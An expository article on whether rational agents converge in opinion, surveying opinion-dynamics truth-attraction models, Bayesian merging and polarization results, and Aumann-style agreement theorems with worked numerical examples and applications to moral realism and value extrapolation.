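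Hegselmann and Krause ran simulations that varied how many agents were attracted to the truth, how strongly they were attracted, where the truth lay, and how wide the confidence bound was. In one example, half the agents were slightly attracted to the truth, and the whole group ended up fairly close to it because the confidence bound was wide enough. *Truth seekers in opinion dynamics models* adds this attraction to the pairwise Deffuant–Weisbuch model and finds qualitatively the same behaviour in groups of 500, including one where only 2% of agents are attracted to the truth.

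### Can the others keep truth-attracted people from the truth?

Hegselmann and Krause conjectured from their simulations that truth-attracted agents always converge to the truth, whatever the other agents do. Kurz and Rambau (2014) proved this in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*. The proof is difficult because agents who are not attracted to the truth can pull truth-attracted agents away from it, even after they have reached it.

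Suppose the right answer is 20% and the confidence bound is 20 points. Anna starts at 40% with a pull of 0.1 toward the right answer, and Ben starts at 1% with no pull.

| Round | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 27.0 | 1.0 |
| 29 | 20.9 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| 71 | 19.0 | 18.9 |

By round 29 Anna has nearly reached the truth, but she has also just come close enough to Ben to hear him. Her opinion drops by nine points, and she isn't within a point of the truth again until round 71. If Ben had started nearer to 0, this setback would have come later, and it can come arbitrarily late. So steady progress doesn't rule out a later setback, however many rounds it has lasted.

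The interruption also helps by bringing Ben to the truth, an effect that Kurz and Rambau use in their proof. Their "hope interval" runs from the lowest to the highest opinion that a chain of close-enough opinions connects to the truth-attracted agents. It extends to the truth itself if all of those agents are on one side of it. People outside the interval are lost, but those inside can never move past its ends, so it never gets longer. Kurz and Rambau show that whenever people pull truth-attracted agents away from the truth, those people move closer to it themselves. Eventually the interval shrinks to nothing, or the truth-attracted agents are no longer influenced by anyone who was holding them back. *The Total s-Energy of a Multiagent System* (2010) covers opinions with any number of dimensions, as long as all opinions within the bound count equally.

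The result fails if influence runs only one way. Suppose Ben stays at 10% and listens to nobody, but Anna still listens to him. She settles at 11.8%, much closer to Ben's 10% than to the true value of 20%. One dogmatist whom others take seriously can therefore keep a group from agreeing on the truth, though people who listen back cannot, however many there are.

### Noisy evidence and richer beliefs

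Real evidence contains errors, so in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause model I* and related work, Douven and Riegler (2010) extended the model so that agents are pulled toward the truth plus a new random error each time. Groups whose members gave more weight to each other's opinions took longer to get near the truth but ended up closer to it. Giving some agents more influence than others made no significant difference, even when some had much better evidence.

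The gain comes from averaging out errors. If Anna works alone with a pull of 0.1, her typical long-run error is 23% of the typical error in one piece of evidence. If she belongs to a group of ten who all hear each other and have independent errors, her typical error falls to about 12%. As with plain averaging, any error that everyone shares remains.

Averaging also needs a substitute when beliefs aren't numbers. If Anna accepts two moral principles and Ben thinks only that at least one of them is right, their views have no obvious midpoint. In *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III* (Riegler and Douven 2009), each agent holds a theory about four statements. The statements can be true or false in 16 combinations, and a theory lists the combinations that the agent considers possible, so there are 65,536 possible theories. Agents update by a kind of majority vote on each combination, counting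 the evidence as a vote alongside those of the agents they listen to. The evidence is always correct but may be vague.

In one set of simulations, the evidence differed from the true theory on 1.87 combinations on average, and after 100 rounds the agents differed from the true theory on only about 0.7. With vaguer evidence, which differed on 4.56, the agents still ended up differing on about 0.96. When Riegler and Douven made the evidence vaguer still, agents did better by ignoring each other. Agents who listened only to theories within three combinations of their own made little or no progress, while those who listened to theories within six benefited greatly from talking.

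### When something competes with the truth

*Opinion dynamics of social learning with a conflicting source* (2020) compares two ways of modelling attraction to the truth and finds that when access to the truth is more restricted, having more truth-attracted agents does little to help the group reach it. When the model also includes a misleading source, such as a radical group or a media outlet, the group can still agree on the truth in some cases, but in many others it splits between the truth-attracted agents and the rest.

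If everyone is pulled towards both the truth and a misleading source, they may agree on something that neither supports. Suppose the truth is 20%, the misleading source recommends 80%, and everyone feels a pull of 0.1 towards the first and 0.05 towards the second. The funnel argument still applies, but everyone ends at 40%. To the people involved, this looks just like agreement on the truth.

*Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) adds an AI that people can consult, whose answers are based only on the average of their opinions. Rodrigo expected the AI to speed up agreement on the truth when everyone is truth-attracted, but it sometimes delayed agreement. It can be more useful when only some people are truth-attracted. If everyone gives its answer some weight, even when that answer is far from their own view, the truth-attracted people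 keep influencing everyone else through it.

People may also know the truth and not say it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance*, model a group whose members all privately recognise the truth but don't know that the others do. (A classic study found that students privately opposed binge drinking but went along with it because they misjudged what their peers thought.) Each person dislikes both disagreeing with others and departing from the truth, and changes what they say only if neither discomfort gets worse.

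Suppose three friends all say 10% but privately think 20%. None of them can switch to 20%, because whoever did would disagree with the other two. If Anna says 20% from the start, Ben can join her, because he disagrees with one friend whichever number he gives. Chloe can then follow. In a group of four, one honest person isn't enough, because each of the others hears two people say 10%.

Luo and colleagues prove that no network guarantees agreement on the truth if nobody expresses it at first. In their simulations, people were most likely to agree on the truth in moderately sparse, well-mixed networks. Their result differs from the Funnel theorem because they assume people never give up any agreement with others to get closer to the truth. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, people always give up a little agreement for a little truth, so they all reach the truth eventually.

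### Could it be a moral truth?

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral facts. A traditional argument against it is that such facts should have produced more agreement than we see. Gustafsson and Peterson (2010), in *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement*, tested this argument with a version of the truth-attraction model. Each person's opinion is a number representing how praiseworthy an act such as abortion is, and the moral fact is a fixed number that pulls everyone's opinion towards it.

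Gustafsson and Peterson deliberately made agreement difficult in their simulation. Each of 50 people gives their own previous view 200 times as much weight as the average of the similar views they hear. Temporary authorities attract people, sudden political shifts move opinions, and people who die are replaced by successors with slightly different views. Disagreement lasted when there was no moral fact, but the group reached consensus within 1,000 rounds when there was one, even when it had a third of the influence of a single authority. Repeating the simulation 10,000 times with randomly varied settings gave broadly similar results. Gustafsson and Peterson concluded that moral facts about abortion probably don't exist, or don't affect opinions much.

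This conclusion depends on how long a round lasts. When no authority is in range, the weaker fact has 1/202 of the influence on a person's next opinion, so on its own it takes about 140 rounds to halve the distance between that person's opinion and the fact. That is under 12 years if people reconsider their views every month, but 140 years if they reconsider them once a year, which Gustafsson and Peterson also allow. They point to at least a century of free debate about abortion, but if people revise their views only once a year, a century of disagreement is weak evidence against an influence of this size.

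Agreement on the truth also depends on the update rule. Vallinder and Olsson (2013), in *Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?*, used a Bayesian model in which people judge a yes-or-no moral question and keep revising how much they trust each source. Even when everyone's own moral inquiries were right 75% of the time, a substantial minority typically ended up believing the falsehood. If people began by distrusting each other, they could split evenly. For example, two distrustful people who both lean towards yes may treat each other's arguments as evidence for no. Once one of them changes sides, each takes the other's arguments as further evidence for their own side.

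Gustafsson and Peterson accept that some assumptions make moral facts compatible with lasting disagreement. When they added a permanent authority opposed to the fact to their model, two camps persisted. They rejected this as a description of real moral debate, because actual opinions fill the range between the extremes and people sometimes leave a camp they have joined.

A realist who used the Funnel theorem as a reason to expect agreement after enough reflection would be assuming something sceptics dispute, that moral truth attracts everyone, including people who reason badly or have no wish to know it. Realism doesn't imply this. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* lists three essential parts of realism: moral judgments can be true or false, some are true, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Most realists add that people can know some of these truths, but truths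 can be knowable without attracting everyone. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, defends objective moral truths while staying largely agnostic about whether moral facts cause anything.

Anyone who uses the theorem therefore has to identify what draws people towards the truth. For the weight of an ox, a set of scales is enough. For a moral question, it might be argument, or the experience of living with the consequences of a view, but they would need to show that these move people towards the moral truth and not just towards each other.

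### What if the attractor isn't the truth?

The Funnel theorem holds for any fixed T, true or not, so an anti-realist can read T as the view that human psychology leads people towards when they are informed and calm. On that reading, people would agree because they have similar minds, and creatures with different minds might agree on something else.

So we can't tell from agreement alone which reading is right. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, even argues that widespread moral agreement counts against realism, because people should disagree much more if moral facts are mind-independent. *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* holds that our moral beliefs would still be much the same if our evolutionary history had been slightly different. We would expect this if shared psychology is the attractor, but a realist can accept it too. The anti-realist reading may be good enough for value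 extrapolation if the aim is to find what humans would agree on, rather than what every possible mind ought to accept.

Human psychology may also contain more than one attractor. Suppose half a group feels a pull of 0.1 towards 0.2, the other half feels an equal pull towards 0.8, and everyone has a confidence bound of 0.25. If they all start at 0.5, the halves settle at 0.47 and 0.53, so they nearly agree on a view that neither half is drawn to. If each half starts at its own attractor, the two are too far apart to influence each other and stay at 0.2 and 0.8. The same people, with the same dispositions, can therefore end up close together or far apart depending on where they start.

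People might be attracted to different answers because they disagree about what counts as evidence. De Langhe (2013) extends the model to groups that use several sets of rules for handling evidence. He finds that the mere possibility of more than one set makes consensus less valuable as evidence and splitting the difference a worse strategy. That possibility is hard to dismiss in ethics, where some people treat a strong intuition as evidence and others treat it as a bias to correct.

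## Do Bayesians who see the same evidence end up agreeing?

In the truth-attraction models, the truth has a fixed weight in every update of an agent's opinion, but nothing explains how agents get access to it. In Bayesian models, agents see evidence, and Bayes' rule determines how much their opinions change. Whether they end up agreeing depends on what they first believed about the world and, less obviously, on what they believed about the evidence.

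Suppose a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. Before any flips, Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that it favours heads, and Ben thinks there is a 90% chance. These are their priors. Their posteriors, the probabilities they hold after seeing evidence, follow from Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false).

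Anna starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a coin favours heads, and Ben starts with odds of 9 to 1. Heads is three times as likely if the coin favours heads as it is if the coin favours tails, so each head multiplies their odds by three and each tail divides them by three. Eight heads and four tails multiply the odds by 81, so Anna ends up 90% confident that the coin favours heads and Ben 99.9% confident.

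Ben's odds were 81 times Anna's at the start, and they stay 81 times hers however many times the coin is tossed. So Bayes' rule, unlike averaging, doesn't draw people towards each other. Anna and Ben come to agree because the evidence drives both of them towards certainty, where a factor of 81 in the odds barely changes the probability. They can move apart first. If Anna had started at 1% and Ben at 10%, three heads in a row would have taken them to 21% and 75%.

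### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Now suppose the coin could have any bias. As in an example from QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions*, Anna starts as if she had already seen one head in nine flips, and Ben as if he had seen eight. Anna first gives heads a probability of 1/9, and Ben gives it 8/9. After n flips with k heads, Anna's probability is (k + 1)/(n + 9) and Ben's is (k + 8)/(n + 9). The gap is 7/(n + 9) however the flips land, so after 100 flips it is about 0.06.

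David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. It covers any kind of data, and forecasts of the whole future as well as the next observation. The main condition is that Ben gives positive probability to every event that Anna gives positive probability, in which case Anna's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's. Anna then gives probability 1 to merging of opinions, which means that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event, given the data so far, goes to zero as the data accumulate. For Ben to be equally sure of merging, Anna must also give positive probability to every event that he gives positive probability.

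The proof follows the ratio Z between the probability that Anna's prior gave to the data so far and the probability that Ben's prior gave to them. By Ben's lights, the expected next value of Z always equals its present value. A quantity like this is a martingale, and a martingale that can't fall below zero eventually settles at a limit. Absolute continuity guarantees that, by Anna's lights too, Z settles, at a finite number above zero. The two people's disagreement about the future is

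d = E|Z∞ − Z| / 2Z,

where Z∞ is the limit and E is Ben's expectation given the data so far. The top goes to zero and the bottom doesn't, so d goes to zero. Put less formally, if Anna and Ben still disagreed about the future, later data would favour one of them and the ratio would keep moving. If 65% of flips land heads, Z settles at about 1/76. The data favour Ben's prior by 76 to 1, and after that they favour neither.

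Merging can be slow. When QuantEcon simulated a coin with a 65% chance of heads, the forecasts for the next flip were only 0.01 apart after 600 flips, but d was still 0.23. Merging was slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, because Ben had nearly ruled them out.

If people do rule something out, their opinions may never merge. Suppose Anna is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time, and Ben is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each gives every other bias a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. Their forecasts for the next flip will always be 0.45 apart. Even if half of a million flips land heads, both will attribute this to chance. Similarly, no evidence can persuade someone that a moral view is right if they start by giving it zero probability.

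Not ruling anything out is harder than it may seem. Suppose Ben gives a 10% chance to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 90% smoothly over all possible biases, while Anna spreads all of her probability smoothly. Anna gives some probability to every range of biases, however narrow, but zero to any exact value, including one half. If the coin is fair, enough tosses will make Ben almost sure that it is exactly fair, but Anna will still give that zero probability.

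Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove a general result that covers such cases. If the shared evidence eventually settles every question, Ben must expect d to go to either 0 or 1. In the example, he gives a 90% chance to merging (d goes to 0) and a 10% chance to the largest possible disagreement (d goes to 1). Even the largest possible disagreement can amount to little, since Anna and Ben would both give the next flip a probability close to one half.

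Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity. When there are uncountably many possibilities, no prior can give positive probability to each of them, and it is unclear whose prior a reasonable person's should be compatible with. But Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that the condition is essentially necessary for opinions to merge, and that it isn't always enough. The theorem assumes that probabilities add up over infinitely many separate events, which Leonard Savage's axioms for rational belief don't require. Some people who satisfy those axioms and have compatible priors disagree for ever. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* concludes that theories of learning need real restrictions on people's initial beliefs, based on how people actually behave.

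### Agreeing about the data but not about what they show

Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the theorem as showing that rational and not too opinionated agents "will agree given enough common data". This is right about forecasts of the data, but the agents can still disagree about the question that people collected the data to answer.

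Suppose Anna and Ben read an endless series of reports on whether a charity saves lives, and 70% of them are favourable. Perhaps the charity works and the reports are right 70% of the time. Or perhaps it doesn't work and the reports are right only 30% of the time, because most of their writers have been misled in the same way. Both explanations predict the same reports. Anna and Ben will agree that the next report has a 70% chance of being favourable, but they can't learn which explanation is correct by reading more reports.

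Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, work out where people like this end up. Let f describe how plausible an agent finds each level of accuracy before seeing any reports, and suppose accuracy doesn't depend on whether the charity works. If the agent starts at 50% on the charity, the final probability that it works is

f(0.7) / (f(0.7) + f(0.3)).

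If Anna finds 70% accuracy four times as plausible as 30%, she ends at 80%. If Ben finds the two equally plausible, he ends at 50%. They have seen the same unlimited evidence, agree about every future report and have made no mistake. Their first opinions about the charity also still affect where they end. If Ben had started at 20%, he would have ended at 20%.

This intermediate outcome doesn't contradict Nielsen and Stewart's law, which allows only complete agreement or the greatest possible disagreement. The law assumes evidence that eventually settles every question, and the reports never settle whether the charity works.

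Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a favourable report need not always count in the charity's favour, so f(0.3) need not be zero. They give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they should start to suspect their instruments.

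The usual model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone knows how accurate the evidence is. Suppose Anna and Ben are both certain that reports are right 80% of the time. When 70% of the reports are favourable, they both become certain that the charity works, but they agree only because neither questions the 80%. However many reports they read, they still expect 80% of future ones to be favourable.

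We can probably be less sure how accurate the evidence is on moral questions than on charities. Anna and Ben might agree on exactly how many people would judge, after careful thought, that distance makes no difference to a duty to help. If such judgments are evidence at all, Anna and Ben could still disagree about how often the judgments are right. An auditor could check some of the reports on a charity by counting survivors, but nobody has an independent record of moral truths to check people's judgments against. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) finds that lasting disagreement also arises when people are unsure, and disagree, about how biased a public source is.

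### How little uncertainty is enough?

A little doubt about the evidence can be enough for lasting disagreement. In an example based on a construction from Acemoglu and colleagues, Anna is 99% sure that the reports' accuracy lies between 73.5% and 74.5%, and Ben is 99% sure that it lies between 75.5% and 76.5%. Each spreads the remaining 1% of probability evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 100%. Both start at 50% on whether the charity works, and 74% of the reports turn out to be favourable.

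| Reports read | Anna's probability that the charity works | Ben's probability that the charity works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.78 |
| 20,000 | above 0.999 | 0.50 |

After 1,000 reports, Ben can't yet tell 74% from 76%, and he is as convinced as Anna. After 20,000, he can tell that the accuracy isn't what he expected. He then relies on the 1% chance he gave to the accuracy being anything at all, under which 74% and 26% are equally plausible, so he returns to 50%. If 76% of the reports had been favourable, Ben would have ended up convinced and Anna would have returned to 50%. Before reading any reports, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and about 99% sure that the other won't.

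Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this can happen in models arbitrarily close to any model in which people know the accuracy exactly. Even a tiny uncertainty about the accuracy can take a form that leaves both people almost certain of a large and lasting disagreement. They also prove that people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before diverging, as Anna's and Ben's do. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 reports would wrongly conclude that the process ends in agreement. Someone who simulates long reflection on values could make the same mistake.

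Small uncertainty doesn't always have this effect. It depends on whether the evidence Anna expects to see would also convince Ben. Suppose Anna confidently expects 60% accuracy, Ben confidently expects 80%, and 60% of the reports are favourable. For Ben, either the charity works and the accuracy is 20 points below what he expected, or it doesn't work and the accuracy is 40 points below. How he weighs these two possibilities depends on the tails of his distribution, meaning how fast plausibility falls as accuracy gets further from his best guess.

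- If Ben's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, the larger surprise is less than a ten-billionth as plausible as the smaller one. He becomes certain that the charity works, as Anna does.
- If plausibility falls only with the square of the distance, the larger surprise is a quarter as plausible as the smaller one, and Ben ends at 80%. Being surer of his best guess wouldn't help, because it would make both surprises less plausible by the same factor.

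So thin tails lead to agreement, while fat tails lead to lasting disagreement, though less of it as the two people's best guesses get closer. People who are unsure how uncertain to be tend to have fat-tailed distributions. For example, a bell curve can become fat-tailed when its width is uncertain.

### Can the same evidence drive Bayesians apart?

In a classic 1979 experiment that Nielsen and Stewart describe, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies and afterwards disagreed more. Many psychologists took this as a sign of irrationality. Researchers have used "polarize" to mean several different things, and whether Bayesians can polarize depends on which one they mean.

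Nielsen and Stewart say that two people polarize on a single claim when the one who thought it less likely lowers their probability and the other raises theirs. In their example, two experts, Anna and Ben, forecast an election with four candidates, two from each party. Anna gives the first party's candidates chances of 1/6 and 1/4, and the second party's candidates 1/3 and 1/4. Ben gives the first party's candidates 1/2 and 1/12, and the second party's candidates 1/4 and 1/6. They then learn that the candidate listed first for each party has won its primary. Anna's probability that the first party will win the election falls from 5/12 to 1/3, because the party has chosen the candidate she thought weaker. Ben's rises from 7/12 to 2/3, because he thought that candidate was the stronger one.

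Both responses are sensible. If two Bayesians start with different probabilities for a claim, they polarize on it exactly when the one who found it less likely thinks the evidence counts against it and the other thinks it counts in favour. Anna and Ben can disagree about which way the evidence points because who wins depends on how strong each candidate is, and they disagree about that too. Jern's *Bayesian Belief Polarization* found in simulations that polarization was relatively common in the Bayesian models it considered.

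Nielsen and Stewart also define global polarization, which is an increase in the largest difference between two people's probabilities for any event. Either kind of polarization can occur without the other. In the election example, the largest difference is 1/3 both before and after the primaries, so there is polarization on one claim but no global polarization. When three heads took Anna from 1% to 21% and Ben from 10% to 75%, there was global polarization about the coin, although both of them moved in the same direction.

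*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) defines polarization more strictly than either of these definitions. It requires two people's beliefs to move towards opposite ends of the scale on every issue at once. Suppose the correct policies on the economy and immigration are each either liberal or conservative. Anna gives a probability of 3/8 to both being liberal, 1/8 to both being conservative, and 1/4 to each mixed combination. Ben's probabilities are the same but with liberal and conservative swapped. They then learn that the mixed combinations are wrong. Anna's probability for the liberal policy rises from 5/8 to 3/4 on each issue, and Ben's falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

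The evidence in this example favors neither the liberal nor the conservative side. It shows only that a liberal answer on one issue goes with a liberal answer on the other, and a conservative answer with a conservative one. Danenberg proves that, with two issues and two positions on each, this is essentially the only kind of evidence that can permanently polarize people on both issues. Evidence that a liberal answer on one issue goes with a conservative answer on the other can't do it. With more positions on each issue, other evidence can also polarize people, but only if it doesn't point decisively to one side.

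Moral philosophers often produce polarizing evidence. For example, an argument might show that people have either both of two duties or neither, without showing which. Someone who leaned towards accepting both will become more confident in each, and someone who leaned towards rejecting both will become more confident that neither exists. So two people can follow the same good arguments, correct the same inconsistencies and end up disagreeing more.

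Bayesians can polarize only within limits. The table gives Danenberg's results for the two-issue case, where one person's probabilities must fall and the other's rise for every claim listed.

| Claims on which they must move apart | After one piece of evidence | After unlimited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The conservative policy is right on the economy; it is right on immigration | Possible | Possible |
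| Those two, and it is right on both | Possible | Impossible |
| Those three, and it is right on at least one | Impossible | Impossible |

The second row changes because unlimited evidence either rules a combination out or leaves it possible. If "conservative on both" remains possible, everyone's probability for it rises as other combinations are ruled out. In the example, Anna's goes from 1/8 to 1/4 even as she becomes more liberal on each issue, and Ben's goes from 3/8 to 3/4. Lasting polarization of any of these kinds also requires at least two possibilities that no amount of evidence can distinguish. Otherwise, people who ruled nothing out at the start all converge on the truth.

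In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst thinks that polarization often has rational causes but objects that these models leave out an important feature of it. People's political beliefs often change in ways they could have predicted, for instance because they sort themselves into like-minded groups. Standard Bayesians can't expect such a shift, because their current probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

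Another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples shows what this rules out. Anna thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening, and Ben thinks it has a 90% chance. They are about to toss a fair coin, and they consider the claim that the coin will land heads if the event happens and tails if it doesn't. Both give this claim a probability of one half. If the coin lands heads, Anna's probability for the claim moves to 10% and Ben's to 90%. If it lands tails, Anna's moves to 90% and Ben's to 10%. Both can be certain before the toss that it will make them disagree about the claim, but neither can predict which way they will move.

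The same restriction applies to reflection on values, if it is a kind of Bayesian learning. Suppose Anna expects that another fifty years of thought would make her give away more of her income, because she would see better reasons to. She should then already be more inclined to think that she ought to. An outsider might still predict how her opinion would change, but only by knowing something she doesn't.

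## Can people who start from the same prior agree to disagree?

Bayesians who watch the same coin tosses have nothing to learn from each other's opinions, but they can learn from them if they have seen different evidence. Suppose again that a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and that Anna and Ben both start at 50% on whether it favours heads. Anna privately sees two heads and moves to 90%. Ben privately sees one tail and moves to 25%. If they tell each other only these two figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Anna's evidence multiplies the odds by nine and Ben's divides them by three, so both move to 75%.

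If each had seen one head, both would have said 75%, and on hearing this both would have moved to 90%. Averaging their opinions would have left them at 75%. People who already agree can make each other more confident, because each opinion reflects evidence the other person didn't have.

Anna can infer Ben's evidence from his opinion only because she knows his prior. In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

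### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if neither person knows the other's evidence.

The proof uses a finite list of states, each a full description of how things might be. Each person's information partition divides these states into cells, and the person learns only which cell contains the true state. A full description includes what each person knows, so both people know both partitions.

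We can build a set of states, C, by starting with the true state and adding every state that shares one of Anna's or Ben's cells with it. We then add every state that shares a cell with any of those, and continue until there are none left to add. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in C.

Now suppose it is common knowledge that Anna gives event E a probability of p. She must then give it probability p in each of her cells within C, so for each of these cells

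P(E and the cell) = p × P(the cell).

Her cells fill C without overlapping, so adding these equations gives P(E and C) = p × P(C). If it is common knowledge that Ben's probability is q, the same argument with his cells gives P(E and C) = q × P(C), so p = q.

The last step works only if P is the same in both equations. If Anna and Ben have different priors, each one's opinion still matches their own prior probability of E given C, but those two probabilities can differ.

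### How talking creates common knowledge

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that people can reach this point by repeatedly telling each other their probabilities. Suppose there are nine equally likely states. Anna's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and Ben's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. They want to know whether the true state is in {3,4}. The true state is 1.

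| Speaker | Probability announced | States this publicly rules out | What the speaker would have said in those states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| Anna | 1/3 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 1/3 | None | – |

Anna and Ben know each other's opinions before either speaks. Anna knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and in all of these Ben would say 1/2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and in all of these Anna would say 1/3. So they disagree and both know it, which the theorem allows because their opinions aren't yet common knowledge. Ben can't rule out state 4, and in state 4 Anna couldn't rule out 5 or 6, where Ben would say 0.

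So neither of them learns anything new about the other's opinion from the first two announcements. But after Ben says 1/2, Anna would be certain of state 4 if she were in the cell {4,5,6}. When she repeats 1/3, Ben learns that she isn't in that cell, and he changes his mind.

Agreement can take longer. If the question is whether the state is 1, 5 or 9, the announcements run 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/3. Anna and Ben each repeat their estimates before Ben changes his to 1/3, and someone who stopped listening after four announcements would probably call them stubborn. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) counts a dialogue as over only when neither person will ever change their mind again.

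The exchange of opinions must end if there are finitely many states, because the announcements can publicly rule out only finitely many of them. Once further announcements would rule out nothing, both opinions are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

The shared opinion may still leave out most of the evidence. Suppose Anna sees how one fair coin landed and Ben sees how another landed, and they want to know whether the coins match. Whatever they see, each says 50%. They agree immediately, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare. If Ben's coin lands heads 51% of the time, Anna says 51% when she sees heads and 49% when she sees tails, so Ben learns what she saw. But if she rounds to the nearest ten, she says 50% either way and Ben learns nothing. If moral opinions work in a similar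 way, people who agree on a moral view without exchanging reasons may have left much of what they know unused.

Real conversations may not reach common knowledge. In *We Can't Foresee to Disagree*, the economist Robin Hanson asks how often they get to a point where everyone is sure that nobody has changed their mind since last speaking. He proved a version of the agreement result that doesn't need this. Once Anna announces whether she expects Ben's next opinion to be above or below hers, she can no longer be right to expect that difference. In the nine-state example, she knows after first saying 1/3 that Ben will say 1/2. But if she adds, "You'll go higher than me," Ben will say 1/3 instead, because she would add that only if her cell were {1,2,3}.

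### How many messages do they need?

Aaronson found in *The Complexity of Agreement* that people who start from the same prior can reach agreement within a lifetime. This matters because agreement in principle would mean little if it took longer. He had expected to find that it did, and that this explained why honest, rational people disagree.

Suppose two people with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. Aaronson proves that, regardless of the number of possible states, after at most 1/(δε²) messages their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. They need at most 64 messages to be within 0.25 with probability 75%, and at most 1,000 to be within 0.1 with probability 90%.

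The proof follows the average of the squared estimate over all states. When Ben hears Anna's estimate, his new estimate equals hers plus a correction, and the correction averages zero over all the states in which she would have said the same thing. It follows that

average of (Ben's new estimate)² = average of (Anna's estimate)² + average of (the gap between them)².

As long as the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, each message therefore raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. In the first nine-state example, the average square rises from 2/27 to 3/27 to 4/27 and then stops.

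The messages can also be very crude. Anna and Ben can compare their estimates with those of an observer who has the same prior and hears only what they say. If they say only whether their estimates are well above, well below or close to the observer's, they still need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. For N people in a connected network, the number is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links separating any two of them.

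Working out what to say is harder. Aaronson gives a method that imitates perfect Bayesians closely enough to fool an observer. Its running time doesn't depend on the number of states either, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he accepts is impractical.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because Aaronson calculates the probability of agreement from the shared prior. If Anna and Ben both start out thinking that the true state is almost impossible, they may need far more messages. Aaronson interprets the theorem to mean that both people enter the conversation expecting to agree, which adversaries in real life rarely do.

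Aaronson goes further and argues that if Alice has just said 90%, she should expect Bob's next answer to be 90% on average, even if he said 5% a moment ago. This is true for an observer who knows only what Alice announced, but not always for Alice herself. In the nine-state example, Anna says 1/3 and knows that Ben will answer 1/2. After hearing 1/3, an observer sees a two-thirds chance that Ben will say 1/2 and a one-third chance that he will say 0, which averages 1/3.

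### Many people, many objectives and no common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this approach to groups of people and AI systems that need to agree on several objectives. Each objective gives every state a score between 0 and 1, and the agents have to approximately agree on the expected score for each objective. They may start with different priors.

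With N agents, M objectives and D states for each objective, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term is the amount of communication needed to find a common prior. Agents talk until what they know is compatible with a common prior, then adopt it and follow a version of Aaronson's procedure, which accounts for the second term. D appears because, in the worst case, the agents have to rule out states one by one. If a state consists of the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, there are about 10³⁰ states.

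Nayebi also proves lower bounds. For some objectives and priors, no procedure can work with fewer than about MN² log(1/ε) bits. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, D. A stronger bound, MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), grows with D, where ν measures how far apart the priors are. Its proof covers only agents who build a common prior by one particular method and whose beliefs shift by a limited factor with each bit they hear, so a different procedure might avoid the growth with D.

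The upper bound seems to need a further assumption. Its proof relies on the claim that as long as agents disagree, one of them will soon hear something surprising and rule out a state. But suppose Anna gives heads a 30% chance and Ben gives it 75%, each knows the other's prior, and neither has any private information. Neither announcement surprises anyone, so they can repeat their figures forever. The argument works only if what the agents know between them is enough to overcome the difference in their priors.

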